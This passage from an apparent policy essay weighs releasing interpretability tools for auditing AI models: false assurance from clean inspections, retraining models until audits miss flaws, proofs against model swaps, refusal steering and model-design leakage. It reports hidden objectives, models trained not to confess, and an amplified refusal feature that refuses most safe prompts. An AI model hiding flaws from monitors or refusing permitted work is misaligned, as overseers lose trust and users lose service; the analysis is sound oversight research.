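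Gaps in the release also limited the tests. Wu and colleagues could not include Gemma 2 27B because no public list of concepts existed for its SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen suspected that popular topics steered better because they were common in Gemma Scope's training text, but they could only speculate because they didn't know whether that text included Stack Exchange.

The remaining findings depended more on open weights, published methods and training code than on finished dictionaries. The findings as a whole therefore support opening models and methods more strongly than releasing trained tools for closed models.

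Trained tools also become outdated quickly. Google DeepMind lowered the priority of basic SAE research within a year of releasing Gemma Scope, and by May 2026, five months after Gemma Scope 2, Neuronpedia already listed SAEs for Gemma 4. A standing duty to publish SAEs would have to keep up with both new models and changing methods, or developers would soon be meeting it with expensive tools that auditors no longer wanted. Old suites keep more of their value for research than for auditing. Jørgensen and Hansen were still correcting earlier claims about Gemma Scope almost two years after its release, when Google had moved on to newer models.

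## Could a clean inspection give false assurance?

Outside researchers have mostly tested whether released tools find things already known to be in a model. When an auditor inspects a model and finds nothing, the result is harder to interpret, because either the model is sound or the tool missed a problem.

The value of a clean result depends on how often the tool catches real flaws. Suppose one model in ten has a certain hidden flaw, and the tool never raises a false alarm. If the tool catches the flaw 90% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance of a flaw from 10% to 1.1% (0.01 / 0.91). But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report success rates of only 12% to 15% for their natural language autoencoder (NLA) in the hidden-objective game. At 12%, one clean run lowers the chance only to 8.9%. Ten clean runs would lower it to 3% if they were independent, but they all use the same tool and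 so tend to miss the same flaws.

### What the tool leaves out

An SAE describes only the part of an activation that it reconstructs. Replacing the real activations with an SAE's output raised Gemma 2 2B's prediction loss by 1.6% in a test by Paulo and colleagues. In a test by Gao and colleagues, the same replacement reduced GPT-4 to the level of a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power. The two results may be closer than they look, because loss falls slowly as computing power grows. NLAs leave out 20% to 40% of the variance in activations.

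Even a very small reconstruction error can contain information that affects the model's reply. In the earlier toy example, the SAE turned the activation (1.3, 1.6) into (1.236, 1.648), with an error of 0.15% of the squared length. Suppose a later block of the model responds to the direction (0.8, −0.6). The block gets 0.8 × 1.3 − 0.6 × 1.6 = 0.08 from the real activation but 0.8 × 1.236 − 0.6 × 1.648 = 0 from the reconstruction, so everything it uses is in the error. If the block multiplies that 0.08 by a large weight, it could determine the reply, while an auditor reading the features would see only "contract law".

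Averages also hide rare behaviour. If an SAE erases something that matters at one token in 100,000, and the loss on that token rises by 5, the average loss rises by only 0.00005, which nobody would notice.

An inspection can also miss a concept because it is in a layer that nobody examined or because the SAE's dictionary has no feature for it. Both happened in the hidden-objective game, where an NLA at a later layer missed the idea of reward-model bias and the SAE had no feature for it. SAEs and linear probes may miss information that the model doesn't store along a single direction. NLAs can in principle read such information, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that a model can't put everything it represents into words. For example, a model with a planted backdoor may be unable to describe the trigger even when other tools can detect it.

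The computation required also limits coverage. An NLA generates about 500 tokens for every activation it describes, so describing every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens is impractical, and auditors have to sample. If 20 tokens in a 5,000-token reply contain the evidence, a random sample of 50 tokens will miss all of them about 82% of the time. Sampling seems to explain much of the NLA's undercount in the blackmail test. However, the descriptions of tokens right next to the model's written suspicion didn't mention it either, so a larger sample might not have solved the problem.

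### What the descriptions get wrong

An inactive feature is reassuring only if its label is right. An auditor might search a feature dictionary for "deception", pick a feature that responds to the word rather than the act, and be falsely reassured when it never fires. The tests on Gemma Scope showed how often users who rely on published labels end up with a poor detector.

A different weakness of NLA descriptions is that they contain false statements. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary text and had a smaller Claude model check its claims about that text. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details. For instance, the NLA wrongly described a passage on Korean historical records as referring to a particular chronicle. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, so more training of the same kind probably wouldn't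 reduce it.

The researchers found two partial checks on whether a claim was true. True claims were more likely than false ones to recur in the descriptions of several nearby tokens. Deleting a true claim also harmed the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one, but this measure was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true.

They also tested whether the two halves of the NLA had developed a private code, in which words don't mean what they appear to mean. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so they found little sign of one. But in some early runs that skipped the initial training on summaries, the descriptions became garbled while the reconstruction scores rose. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote those summaries by imagining what a model would be thinking about as it read a passage,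 and the researchers acknowledge that this introduced unknown biases.

The tests of false claims all involve statements about the text the model was reading, which anyone can check. An auditor mostly wants to know what the model was planning or believed, and no text exists to check those claims against. The model that writes the descriptions is a capable language model, so it could infer things that the activation doesn't contain, and it could presumably supply an innocent explanation as easily as a guilty one.

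People then have to interpret the descriptions. When Opus 4.6 gave its own answer instead of the rigged calculator's, the NLA's descriptions of that token mentioned deception. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive, because the descriptions of earlier tokens didn't mention deception. That seems reasonable, and an attribution graph supported their account of where the number came from. But the graph didn't show whether the model intended to deceive, and the researchers worked for the company that built it. An outside auditor would want to read the descriptions before accepting their conclusion.

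An activation oracle's answers depend on how the auditor words the question. Simple rewordings changed oracles' test scores by up to 10%. When asked why a model had given a particular answer to a question about electronic locks, one oracle gave a confident but made-up explanation about memorable brand names.

### Training a model to pass

An interpretability tool stops being a good check once someone trains the model to pass it. Suppose a developer trains 200 models, 20 of which are flawed, and the tool catches 18 of the 20. If the developer scraps those 18, 182 models pass and two of them are flawed, or 1.1%. Suppose the developer instead retrains the 18 until the tool finds nothing, which removes the flaw in nine and hides it in the other nine. All 200 models then pass, but 11 are flawed, or 5.5%: the nine with hidden flaws and the two the tool missed at the start. Retraining cuts the number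 of flawed models from 20 to 11, but a model that passes is five times as likely to be flawed as it would be if the developer had scrapped the failures.

The developer in this example may sincerely believe that it fixed all 18. Choosing between training runs by their results on the tool would have a similar, though probably weaker, effect. Sheshadri and colleagues found that internal tools slightly hindered an auditor on the models most strongly trained not to confess, even though that training targeted what the models said, not their activations.

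Keeping some tools secret could help, but a developer that withholds a dictionary from the public can still train its model against it. Secret tools protect against the developer only if the auditor holds them without giving the developer access.

An auditor could build such a reserve fairly cheaply by training an SAE on text it chooses itself. Paulo and Belrose's results suggest that this SAE would find a partly new set of features, but they might not be different enough. Both SAEs work from the same activations, so if retraining the model has made a concept hard to find with one, it may be hard to find with the other. The reserve also becomes less useful over time, because the developer learns something about the tool from every finding the auditor reports. If the auditor gets its activations through the developer's interface, the developer can also see which layers the auditor requests.

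Keeping a tool secret also reduces scrutiny of it. Outsiders discovered the problems with Gemma Scope's labels because they could download the SAEs and read the labels. A secret tool may be just as flawed, but only the people relying on it could find out.

As a compromise, the auditor could publish the method and how often it finds planted flaws, but keep the trained tool, the layers it examines and the test prompts private until the audit ends. Exam boards similarly publish the syllabus and past papers but not this year's questions. Other researchers could then check the tool, and the auditor would need a new one for the next model.

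### Is it the same model?

An inspection applies to one set of weights, but the developer may update the model a week later or serve a compressed version of it. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) points out that a hosting company might also cheat by replacing an expensive model with a cheaper, weaker one. Users would struggle to detect the swap from the replies alone.

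In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that produces a cryptographic proof that a particular model generated a particular reply (Anthropic, *Progress on provable inference for large language models*, 2026). *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) describes two stages. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint of one exact set of weights. For each request, it then generates a proof that the committed model produced those tokens. The proof reveals nothing about the weights, so in principle a company could use the method for a closed model.

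Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's open-weight model with 400 billion parameters. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the commitment takes about 39 minutes to compute and covers roughly 16 million requests. The proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 17 seconds. 智东西's *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (2026) reports that an earlier open-source system, VerInf, took about 17.7 hours to check a proof for 1,000 tokens from the same model, though on different hardware.

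The commitment would link the inspection to the service. The auditor would confirm that the weights it inspected match the published commitment, and include the commitment in its report. Anyone who later received a reply with a valid proof could check the proof against that commitment. If they matched, the reply came from the model that the auditor inspected. If the developer changed the weights, it would need a new commitment, and readers would know that the audit might no longer apply. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a workshop on verifying AI systems, reports considerable interest in this use. Developers also have a reason to want it, since it would help them detect insiders who tamper with a model in service.

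A valid proof would show which weights produced a reply, but not whether those weights are safe or whether the auditor inspected them well. A new commitment wouldn't show how much the model had changed, so an auditor couldn't use it to tell a trivial update from a dangerous one. The proof covers a reply's tokens but not the activations, so an auditor who relies on activations supplied by the developer would need other evidence that they are genuine. The proof also depends on the provider's cooperation.

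The software isn't fully verified either. The team used Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, to prove that the protocol is sound. However, Pogorelec notes that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code match, so people have to compare them by hand. The program that generates the proofs has no formal verification, although this matters less because the verifier is meant to reject bad proofs.

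Cost is the main practical obstacle. Generating a proof takes about 72 times as much GPU time as generating the reply, and about 94 times as much under the heaviest load that Anthropic tested. Spot checks would make this affordable, since proving one request in 1,000 would add roughly 7% to 9% to GPU costs. FlashProve generates proofs after the replies, so a checker could pick requests at random once the provider had answered them. If a provider had swapped the model on 1% of requests, 300 random checks would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one swap (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰).

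But the prototype handles at most 1,024 tokens per request, and a provider could use the committed model for short requests and another for long ones. Much of the behaviour that worries auditors, such as an agent taking destructive actions midway through a long task, occurs in transcripts far longer than that.

Other methods need less computation but give weaker guarantees. *TOPLOC* makes a compact fingerprint of a model's intermediate activations, and in its tests it detected every change to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision, without false alarms. But comparing fingerprints requires running the real model, so the method suits a checker who has the weights.

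### Telling lawmakers that the problem is solved

False assurance can also reach people who never read an audit. In 2023, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US president that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved" the "black box" problem, the difficulty of seeing the logic behind a model's conclusions, and that this ensured the integrity of open-source models. The statement's signatories included Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta, and the programmer John Carmack. The firm later made the same claim to the UK Parliament. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page on the advocacy site If Anyone Builds It, which warns about advanced AI, quotes the statement and the replies to it.

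Researchers rejected the claim. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said that almost any machine-learning researcher should have known it was false, and that it was "not within the bounds of reasonable misinterpretation". Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, who had made the same claim at a US Senate forum, conceded under questioning that it wasn't true. Carmack said he hadn't proofread the statement and called it "clearly incorrect". According to *If Anyone Builds It*, none of the signatories is known to have corrected the record with either government.

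The claim came before the first of the main tool releases, in June 2024. Andreessen Horowitz wanted to win an argument about open-source models, and its evidence to the House of Lords, *Andreesen Horowitz—written evidence on Large Language Models*, also praised open source for freeing academics from the restrictions of proprietary platforms. Some researchers thought their own field's optimistic summaries had contributed to the misunderstanding, while others thought this put too little blame on the investors.

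Real successes in interpretability are easy to overstate. In late 2024, the non-profit Transluce demonstrated a tool on Llama 3.1 8B, a model that said 9.11 was bigger than 9.9. Some of the strongest activations were associated with the September 11 attacks, dates and Bible verses. In dates and Bible verses, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed the activations for those two, the model answered correctly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, prominent for arguing that advanced AI threatens humanity, applauded the demonstration but pointed out that knowing roughly what millions of activations relate to is not the same as knowing everything about the meaning of one.

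A release could mislead lawmakers more subtly than the 2023 statement did. A company can truthfully say it has published interpretability tools, and a lawmaker may take this to mean that outsiders can inspect the company's closed products.

### Can open tools correct a false assurance?

Supporters of release can reply that secrecy makes these problems worse. If the tool is public and a developer reports no sign of a certain flaw in a model, other people can rerun the inspection, try another layer or replace the labels. Researchers did this kind of checking in the dispute over steering with Gemma Scope, and the three studies together gave readers a more accurate picture than any one of them alone.

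That dispute, however, was about how good a tool was, not whether a model was safe, and it depended on everyone being able to run Gemma. If Anthropic published a dictionary for a Claude model and reported that a worrying feature had never fired during testing, outsiders couldn't repeat the test. Expertise was enough to rebut the claim that the black box problem was solved because that claim was so broad, but rebutting a narrow claim about a closed model requires access to it.

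Publishing interpretability tools for open-weight models probably exposes more false assurances than it creates. But publishing a dictionary for a closed model without giving outsiders access to the model could create false assurance, because the company would look open to inspection while nobody outside could test what it reported.

### What an audit report should disclose

Readers of an audit report also need to know whether its internal evidence supports its conclusions. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (Yoo, 2026) studied this by giving a language model 60 passages from AI laws and policies and asking it to write a report on each. Every report had to cite evidence from a package, and each entry in the package had a source and a caveat. Some packages contained notes on the passage's wording. Others contained internal evidence, such as SAE features and steering results,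 from Gemma 2 2B as it processed the passage. In one condition, Yoo secretly supplied internal evidence from a different passage. Human reviewers then scored the reports from 1 to 5.

| Evidence in the package | Correctness | Grounding in the passage | Usefulness | Misuse of evidence (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes on the wording | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal evidence | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
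| Both | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
| Internal evidence from another passage | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

The bottom row is the most worrying. With the wrong evidence, 39 of the 60 reports still scored 4 for correctness, because the auditor could reach a sensible conclusion by reading the passage. It then cited irrelevant features as support, and only three of the 39 reports warned that the evidence was weak. Reports had about 10 citations each whether the evidence was right or wrong, so a reader couldn't detect the problem by counting them.

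The experiment was quite different from an audit of a frontier model. It used a small auditor, Qwen 2.5 7B, whose task was to interpret a policy rather than find a flaw in a model. Yoo didn't test whether human auditors would make the same mistake. The packages with both kinds of evidence were also much larger than those with only notes on the wording, which may partly explain why they were more useful.

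Still, two of Yoo's recommendations apply well to audits. An auditor should present the ordinary evidence, such as the model's replies, next to the internal evidence so that readers can compare them. The auditor should also repeat the analysis with internal evidence from an unrelated case. If the conclusions stay the same, the original internal evidence wasn't supporting them.

A report that also dealt with gaps in coverage, retraining and changes to the model might include entries like these, from an invented audit:

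| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Weights match the commitment published on 3 March. The developer has since issued a new one, which this audit does not cover. |
| Coverage | SAEs at 2 of 42 layers, applied to 50 random tokens in each of 2,000 replies |
| Reconstruction error | 18% of variance on average for the audit's own prompts, and 41% for the worst tenth of tokens |
| Labels | The auditor tested the 30 features it relied on with new examples, and dropped 11 |
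| Detection rate | The same procedure found 9 of 20 planted flaws of this type |
| Developer's use of the tool | The developer used the same SAEs to choose between two training runs |
| Control | With internal evidence from another model, 4 of the 6 conclusions stayed the same |

How much assurance a clean result gives depends mostly on the detection rate. If one model in ten has the flaw, a clean result from a procedure that finds 9 of 20 planted flaws lowers the chance that a model has it from 10% to about 5.8%. This assumes that real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones. They may be harder to find because the developer used the SAEs in choosing a training run.

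## Could publication help attackers or competitors?

Anyone can download a published tool, including people who want to get past a model's safeguards and companies that want to copy the model. How much a release helps them depends on the access they already have to the model. An attacker can change an open-weight model at will but sees only the replies of a closed one.

### Attacks on open-weight models

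Someone who has a model's weights can retrain it to answer requests that it would otherwise refuse. Google's terms of use forbid malicious retraining, but Google acknowledges in *Gemma* (2024), its report on the first Gemma models, that it cannot prevent this. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company cannot revoke access to an open-weight model or add protections after releasing it.

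Researchers have also weakened refusals by altering a model's activations as it runs. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Brien, Majercak et al., 2024) cites several such studies, and most research on steering refusals didn't use a sparse autoencoder. Attackers can therefore weaken an open model's refusals without a published dictionary. At most, a dictionary makes the job easier, because they can start from labelled features, and more precise, if changing one feature disturbs the rest of the model less than retraining would.

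Both advantages look small. The labels are often a poor guide to what a feature does. In the steering tests on Gemma, a form of retraining that takes little compute steered the model better than SAE features did, and it kept a narrower lead after Arad and colleagues selected better features. Those tests used harmless concepts, so they are only indirect evidence about attacks.

Strong steering also makes a model less accurate. McGrath and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B about the Andromeda galaxy while steering it to talk like a pirate. At a strength of 0.6, the reply was fully in pirate style and got most facts right, apart from the galaxy's size. At 1.0 many of the facts were wrong, and at 1.4 all of them were. *Qwen-Scope* describes an attempt to use steering to produce better answers for training. Steering easily induced bad behaviour but couldn't produce correct answers to problems that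 need precise reasoning in several steps. So an attacker might break a refusal and still get unreliable technical instructions. This would do little to prevent misuse that doesn't depend on accuracy, such as harassment.

Publication also saves attackers much less money than it saves auditors. An attacker needs only one change that works, perhaps at a single layer, and can train one SAE for tens of dollars. An auditor who wants to know what else the model contains needs tools for many layers, which cost far more. A ready-made tool also partly replaces the skill an attacker needs, but someone who can steer a model with a downloaded SAE can probably also retrain the model with free software.

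Tools for an open model could threaten a closed one in one way, by helping attackers find jailbreaks that work on both. McDougall and colleagues list finding new jailbreaks among the research problems that Gemma Scope 2 might help with, alongside detecting and fixing them. A jailbreak is text, so an attacker who finds one by studying Gemma can try it on Gemini or any other chat service. It may not work there, and the developer can run the same search first.

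### Attacks on closed models

An attacker can't run a published dictionary on a closed model or use it to steer the model, because the activations stay on the developer's servers. Only the dictionary's labels could help the attacker.

Labels could reveal something about how the model's safeguards are organised. If a dictionary has separate features for several kinds of dangerous request, an attacker learns which kinds the model distinguishes and may guess at others that it doesn't recognise. The guess would be weak, because a label describes what makes a feature fire, not whether the model relies on that feature when it refuses, and a missing label may only mean that the dictionary has a gap. An attacker can also learn a lot about what a model refuses by asking it.

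The labels would be more sensitive if the developer also used the same features to monitor its service for misuse, because they would reveal some of what the monitor looks for. The developer could publish its research dictionary and keep the monitor's features private, although the two may overlap. Someone who stole the model's weights could make full use of the dictionary, but could also simply retrain the model without it.

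### Strengthening refusals with the same features

Defenders can use these features too. O'Brien and colleagues trained an SAE on Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, and amplified a feature that influences refusal. The table gives the results on one set of safe and unsafe prompts and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test.

| Phi-3 Mini | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
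| Unchanged | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% |
| With a written instruction to consider safety | 69.5% | 18.1% | 68.0% |
| Refusal feature amplified moderately | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% |
| Refusal feature amplified strongly | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% |

At the strongest setting, the model refused nearly all the unsafe prompts, but it also refused two-thirds of the safe ones and lost much of its general ability. O'Brien and colleagues also tried attacks that build up over several turns. Strong amplification cut the attacks' success rate from 56% to 33%, and the written instruction cut it to 29% with almost no drop in MMLU score.

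*REINS* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2026) later got better results with a method that suppresses features that support the harmful answer, strengthens features that support refusal, and intervenes only when the prompt itself looks risky. The team wrote 900 harmful requests, each hidden in a plausible context such as running a crowdfunding campaign. On Qwen3.5 4B, the method cut harmful replies from 90.3% to 26.7% and raised refusals from 3.7% to 62.7%. The score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell only from 50.0% to 49.9%, but it dropped to 45.4% when the method intervened on every prompt. Altering random features left harmful replies at about 90%, so disruption alone doesn't explain the improvement.

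The starting rate of 90.3% is unusually high, partly because Ding and colleagues had revised the requests until they worked on this same model. The model was also a base model, without the safety training that a chat version gets. On three existing sets of harmful prompts, the unchanged model gave harmful replies about half the time, and the method reduced that rate too.

SAE features can also improve safety training. The Qwen team looked for safety-related features that its training examples rarely activated, and generated new examples to activate them. Training on 4,000 real and 4,000 of these synthetic examples gave a safety score of 77.75, compared with 71.75 for 8,000 real examples and 78.75 for 120,000. The score gives equal weight to resisting attacks and to answering harmless requests. The gain over 8,000 real examples came entirely from fewer wrongful refusals, which fell from 34.5%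 to 20.5%. Attacks succeeded slightly more often, at 24% compared with 22%.

These results don't fully cancel out the risk of misuse. A defence that alters activations works only while whoever runs the model keeps it on, so it can protect a hosted service from its users but not an open model from someone who has downloaded it. The developer of a closed model can use such defences without publishing anything. O'Brien and colleagues trained their own SAEs, as did Ding and colleagues. Publishing a developer's dictionary mainly helps the many companies that run open models and want to make them safer, by sparing them this work.

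### Can a licence forbid misuse?

The download page for one of the *Qwen-Scope* dictionaries includes contractual terms intended to prevent misuse. They prohibit people from using interpretability tools, outside scientific research, to "interfere with model capabilities" or to create and spread harmful content. Violators automatically lose their authorisation, and the project's owner has the final say on what the rule means.

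Alibaba would struggle to enforce this rule against a determined attacker. The files run on the user's own computer, and Alibaba has no record of what the user does with them. Ending someone's authorisation doesn't delete their copy. The rule works better against those who act in public, such as a company that sells a modified Qwen model, because Alibaba can see what they do and they have something to lose.

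An attacker who did worry about the licence could switch to another tool. Ding and colleagues published their own SAEs for Qwen3.5 2B, a model that the Qwen team's suite also covers. Their download page, *REINS-SAE*, lists the Apache 2.0 licence, which has no such ban.

The rule also creates a problem for auditors. Steering a model to test a feature's label deliberately interferes with the model's capabilities, and a paid audit may not count as scientific research. The project's owner would decide whether it does, which is a conflict of interest when the owner belongs to the company under audit. Taken literally, the rule could even stop a business from suppressing a Chinese-language feature to keep stray Chinese out of English replies, a use the Qwen team itself demonstrates. So the restriction probably deters careful users more than attackers. The team doesn't claim the rule is sufficient,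 and concedes in its paper that interpretability research lacks adequate safeguards against misuse.

### Did developers assess misuse before release?

Developers have examined the risks of releasing models much more closely than the risks of releasing interpretability tools. Before it released gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI retrained the model as an attacker might, to make it as capable as possible in biology, chemistry and hacking. The retrained model stayed below the company's threshold for high risk. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model already scored close to the retrained model. In a briefer assessment, *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) concluded that releasing Google's Gemma 3 would have a negligible effect on overall risk, given the larger and more powerful open models already available.

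Goodfire gave the most explicit reasoning about whether publishing interpretability tools could help attackers. McGrath and colleagues wrote in December 2024 that publishing SAEs for the leading open models wouldn't meaningfully affect risks such as biological weapons or mass persuasion, because the models weren't capable enough. They promised to develop safety tests as their work grew. Goodfire also filtered the inputs and outputs of its online service, but this filtering doesn't apply to files people download.

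The paper on Gemma Scope 2 does not assess misuse. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* states in a standard checklist that its SAEs pose "no meaningful misuse risk", but gives no further argument.

That may well be true of SAEs for small open models. But Goodfire's argument weakens as open models improve. An SAE can't draw out an ability the model lacks, but open models have gained many since 2024. A developer could test the risk directly and fairly cheaply by giving two teams the same open model and the same amount of time, but giving only one team the tool. The developer could then see whether that team removes the safeguards faster or does less damage to the model's abilities. None of these releases reported such a test.

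### What a dictionary reveals about a model's design

Companies also have a commercial reason to withhold tools for closed models. Goyal and colleagues note that AI companies resist giving auditors deeper access partly to protect trade secrets. Interpretability tools can reveal details of a model's design. For example, the Qwen-Scope dictionary for Qwen3-30B-A3B has 131,072 features, and its files reveal that the model's activations have 2,048 numbers. They also reveal that the model has 48 layers, because each layer has its own sparse autoencoder.

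| Part of one layer's SAE | Size | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder matrix | 131,072 × 2,048 | 268,435,456 |
| Decoder matrix | 2,048 × 131,072 | 268,435,456 |
| Constants | 131,072 + 2,048 | 133,120 |
| Total for one layer | | 537,004,032 |
| Total for 48 layers | | 25,776,193,536 |

The dictionary has about 537 million parameters per layer and 25.8 billion in total, nearly as many as the 30 billion in the model it describes. Despite the similar sizes, the dictionary is not a near-copy of the model. Its size depends mostly on how many features the Qwen team chose to look for, so one with 32,768 features would be a quarter as large.

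Anyone who opens the files can tell the model's width (the length of its activations) from the shape of the matrices, and its depth (the number of layers) from the number of files. Neither is secret for Qwen3-30B-A3B, which is an open-weight model. If Anthropic published the same files for a current Claude model, it would disclose both.

A model's width and depth reveal less about its size than they used to. A conventional transformer has roughly 12 × depth × width² parameters. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, this gives 12 × 48 × 2,048², or about 2.4 billion, less than a tenth of the true figure. The formula fails because this is a mixture-of-experts model, with many alternative blocks in each layer. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models both have a width of 2,880, but the larger has 36 layers and 117 billion parameters, while the smaller has 24 layers and 21 billion. A competitor who knew only the width and depth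 would miss most of that difference in size.

### What outsiders could already extract

Outsiders have sometimes worked out a closed model's width without its developer's help. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues did so in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), using the ordinary paid interfaces of the time. In its last step, a language model multiplies its final activation by a matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The vocabulary is much larger than the activation, so the scores can't all vary independently.

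Suppose a model has a width of 2 and a vocabulary of three tokens, and the third token's score is always the sum of the other two. An outsider who collects enough sets of scores can see that they vary in only two independent ways and conclude that the width is 2. Carlini and colleagues did the same on a much larger scale, after reconstructing the full set of scores from the few that the interface returned.

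"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" reports the widths of two older OpenAI models, ada (1,024) and babbage (2,048). Extracting the whole final matrix of both, up to a mathematical transformation, cost less than $20. Finding the width of one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo cost about $200, and the researchers estimated that extracting its final matrix would cost about $2,000. OpenAI confirmed the widths and asked the researchers not to publish the one for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was still in use. They published only the widths of ada and babbage, because OpenAI had retired those models and disclosing their widths no longer did any harm.

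OpenAI evidently considered the width of a current model worth protecting. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive, so a published dictionary would now reveal a width that outsiders can't easily learn. Still, Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequence of learning a model's final layer, and no obvious way to extend the attack to other layers. A full set of SAEs would also reveal the model's depth, which the attack did not recover.

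The labels could also expose confidential information. McGrath and colleagues found features in Llama 3.3 70B for details that recur throughout chat data, such as the model's knowledge cutoff date. In a closed model, features like these might point to private training data or confidential instructions. The developer could review the labels before release, but with millions of features, it would need another model to do most of the review.

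### Why transcoders reveal more

Even a perfect SAE wouldn't reveal what the model does next with an activation. But a transcoder imitates an MLP block, so it is an approximate copy of part of the model.

In the earlier toy example, one feature fires at a strength of 2.06 on the activation (1.3, 1.6), and the SAE returns (1.236, 1.648), which is close to the original. A transcoder for the next block might have a feature that fires at the same strength but writes in a different direction, say (−0.5, 1). It would then return (−1.03, 2.06), its estimate of what the block adds. A competitor who has the transcoder can calculate this estimate for any activation without access to the model.

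MLP blocks hold most of a large model's parameters. In gpt-oss-120b, they hold 114.7 billion of 116.8 billion, or about 98%. Accurate transcoders for every layer of a similar closed model would therefore let a competitor approximate the blocks that hold most of the model's parameters. The competitor would still lack the attention blocks and the matrices that convert tokens to activations and back, which hold the other 2%, but could try to train replacements.

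A competitor who used the released tools to reproduce a model would probably get a poor copy. The replacement model that Ameisen and colleagues built often predicted a different next token from the original, even though it kept the original's attention blocks. Competitors can more easily imitate a closed model by training their own on its replies, which Goyal and colleagues note takes only ordinary access.

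It is unclear how much the transcoders would save a competitor who used them as a starting point for further training. But they contain information about the model's internal calculations that its replies don't, and better transcoders, which auditors would want, would also be better copies. A developer therefore has a reasonable case for keeping the transcoders for a current closed model private. The case against publishing SAEs is weaker, since they mostly reveal the model's width and depth. The case is strongest for a natural language autoencoder, because both of its halves start as copies of the model.

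A published method can help competitors more directly than any of these files. The Qwen team explained how to use SAE features in training to reduce unexpected language switching. The technique cut unexpected switches to Chinese in Qwen3 1.7B from 0.81% of replies to 0.22%, and it also worked on models from Google and Meta. Developers have mostly accepted this risk, since methods are what they have published most freely.

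### Ways to release less

A developer can reduce these risks by releasing less, or by releasing later. Each option takes something away from auditors.

| Option | Risk it reduces | Cost to auditors |
|---|---|---|
| Remove features for harmful content | Convenience for attackers | Gaps in the areas that matter most for safety |
| Publish SAEs but not transcoders | Imitation of the model's calculations | No attribution graphs |
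| Cover only a few layers | Disclosure of depth | Concepts at other layers go unseen |
| Wait until the model retires | Attacks on a current product, loss of current trade secrets | No inspection while people are using the model |
| Cover only older models | The same, for longer | Findings may not apply to current models |

Removing features, as Goodfire did with its Llama SAEs, has the clearest precedent of the options but seems the least worthwhile for open models. An attacker with the weights can retrain the model or train a new SAE on text about the missing subject, so the removal is only a minor obstacle. It hinders an auditor more, because the auditor may not notice that features are missing. The auditor also has to persuade the toolmaker to share the removed features, which gives the toolmaker some control over who can do the audit. Filtering millions of features is also unreliable.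 The feature that Neuronpedia labels "provide harmful output" is still in the released SAE, so either the filter missed it or the label is wrong.

Hiding a closed model's design is easier. Gao and colleagues described the layer they studied as five-sixths of the way through GPT-4, which gives its rough position but not the number of layers. Width is harder to hide because it determines the shape of the matrices. Carlini and colleagues suggest disguising it by adding dimensions of random noise to a model's final layer, and a developer could in principle pad the activations and the dictionary similarly. Auditors could still read features from the padded version, but they would have to trust that the padding was harmless.

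Delaying publication until a model is retired works better for protecting trade secrets than for safety. The widths of ada and babbage could be published once OpenAI retired those models, and the same reasoning could apply to a dictionary. But an auditor who gets the tools only after a model is retired can't warn anyone about a flaw before it causes harm. Delay may also offer less protection than it seems to if the next model shares much of the old one's design or safeguards.

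As with a current model, outsiders can use a dictionary for a retired closed model only if they can get the model's activations, so the developer would have to keep the old model running or publish its weights. Outsiders could then check what the developer had reported about the model's internals while the model was in use. The check would come too late for the model's users, but a developer that expected it in a year or two would have a reason to report carefully now.

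## What access can auditors have without a public release?

A developer that keeps its interpretability tools private can still let chosen auditors examine its closed models. It can send them activations through an online service, run their code on its own machines, or bring them into its offices. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI brought auditors in. OpenAI has asked one of its four partners, Goodfire, to analyse its models' internals, but Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

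### Structured access

All of these options are forms of structured access, in which outsiders use a model under controls set by the developer, without getting a copy. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) applies the idea to outside safety research. Bucknall and Trager examined what access published studies had relied on and interviewed researchers about what they needed. They found that insufficient access often limited the research, but that needs varied greatly between research areas. They proposed research APIs, which are interfaces that let a researcher's program query a model, and wanted each project to get the minimum access it needs.

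Auditors can't always state the minimum access they need in advance. In the hidden-objective game, the natural language autoencoder revealed the key idea at one layer but not at a later one. An auditor with access to only the later layer could not have known that an earlier one was more useful. Structured access therefore works better if auditors can request more access as they learn more.

### Sending activations to the auditor

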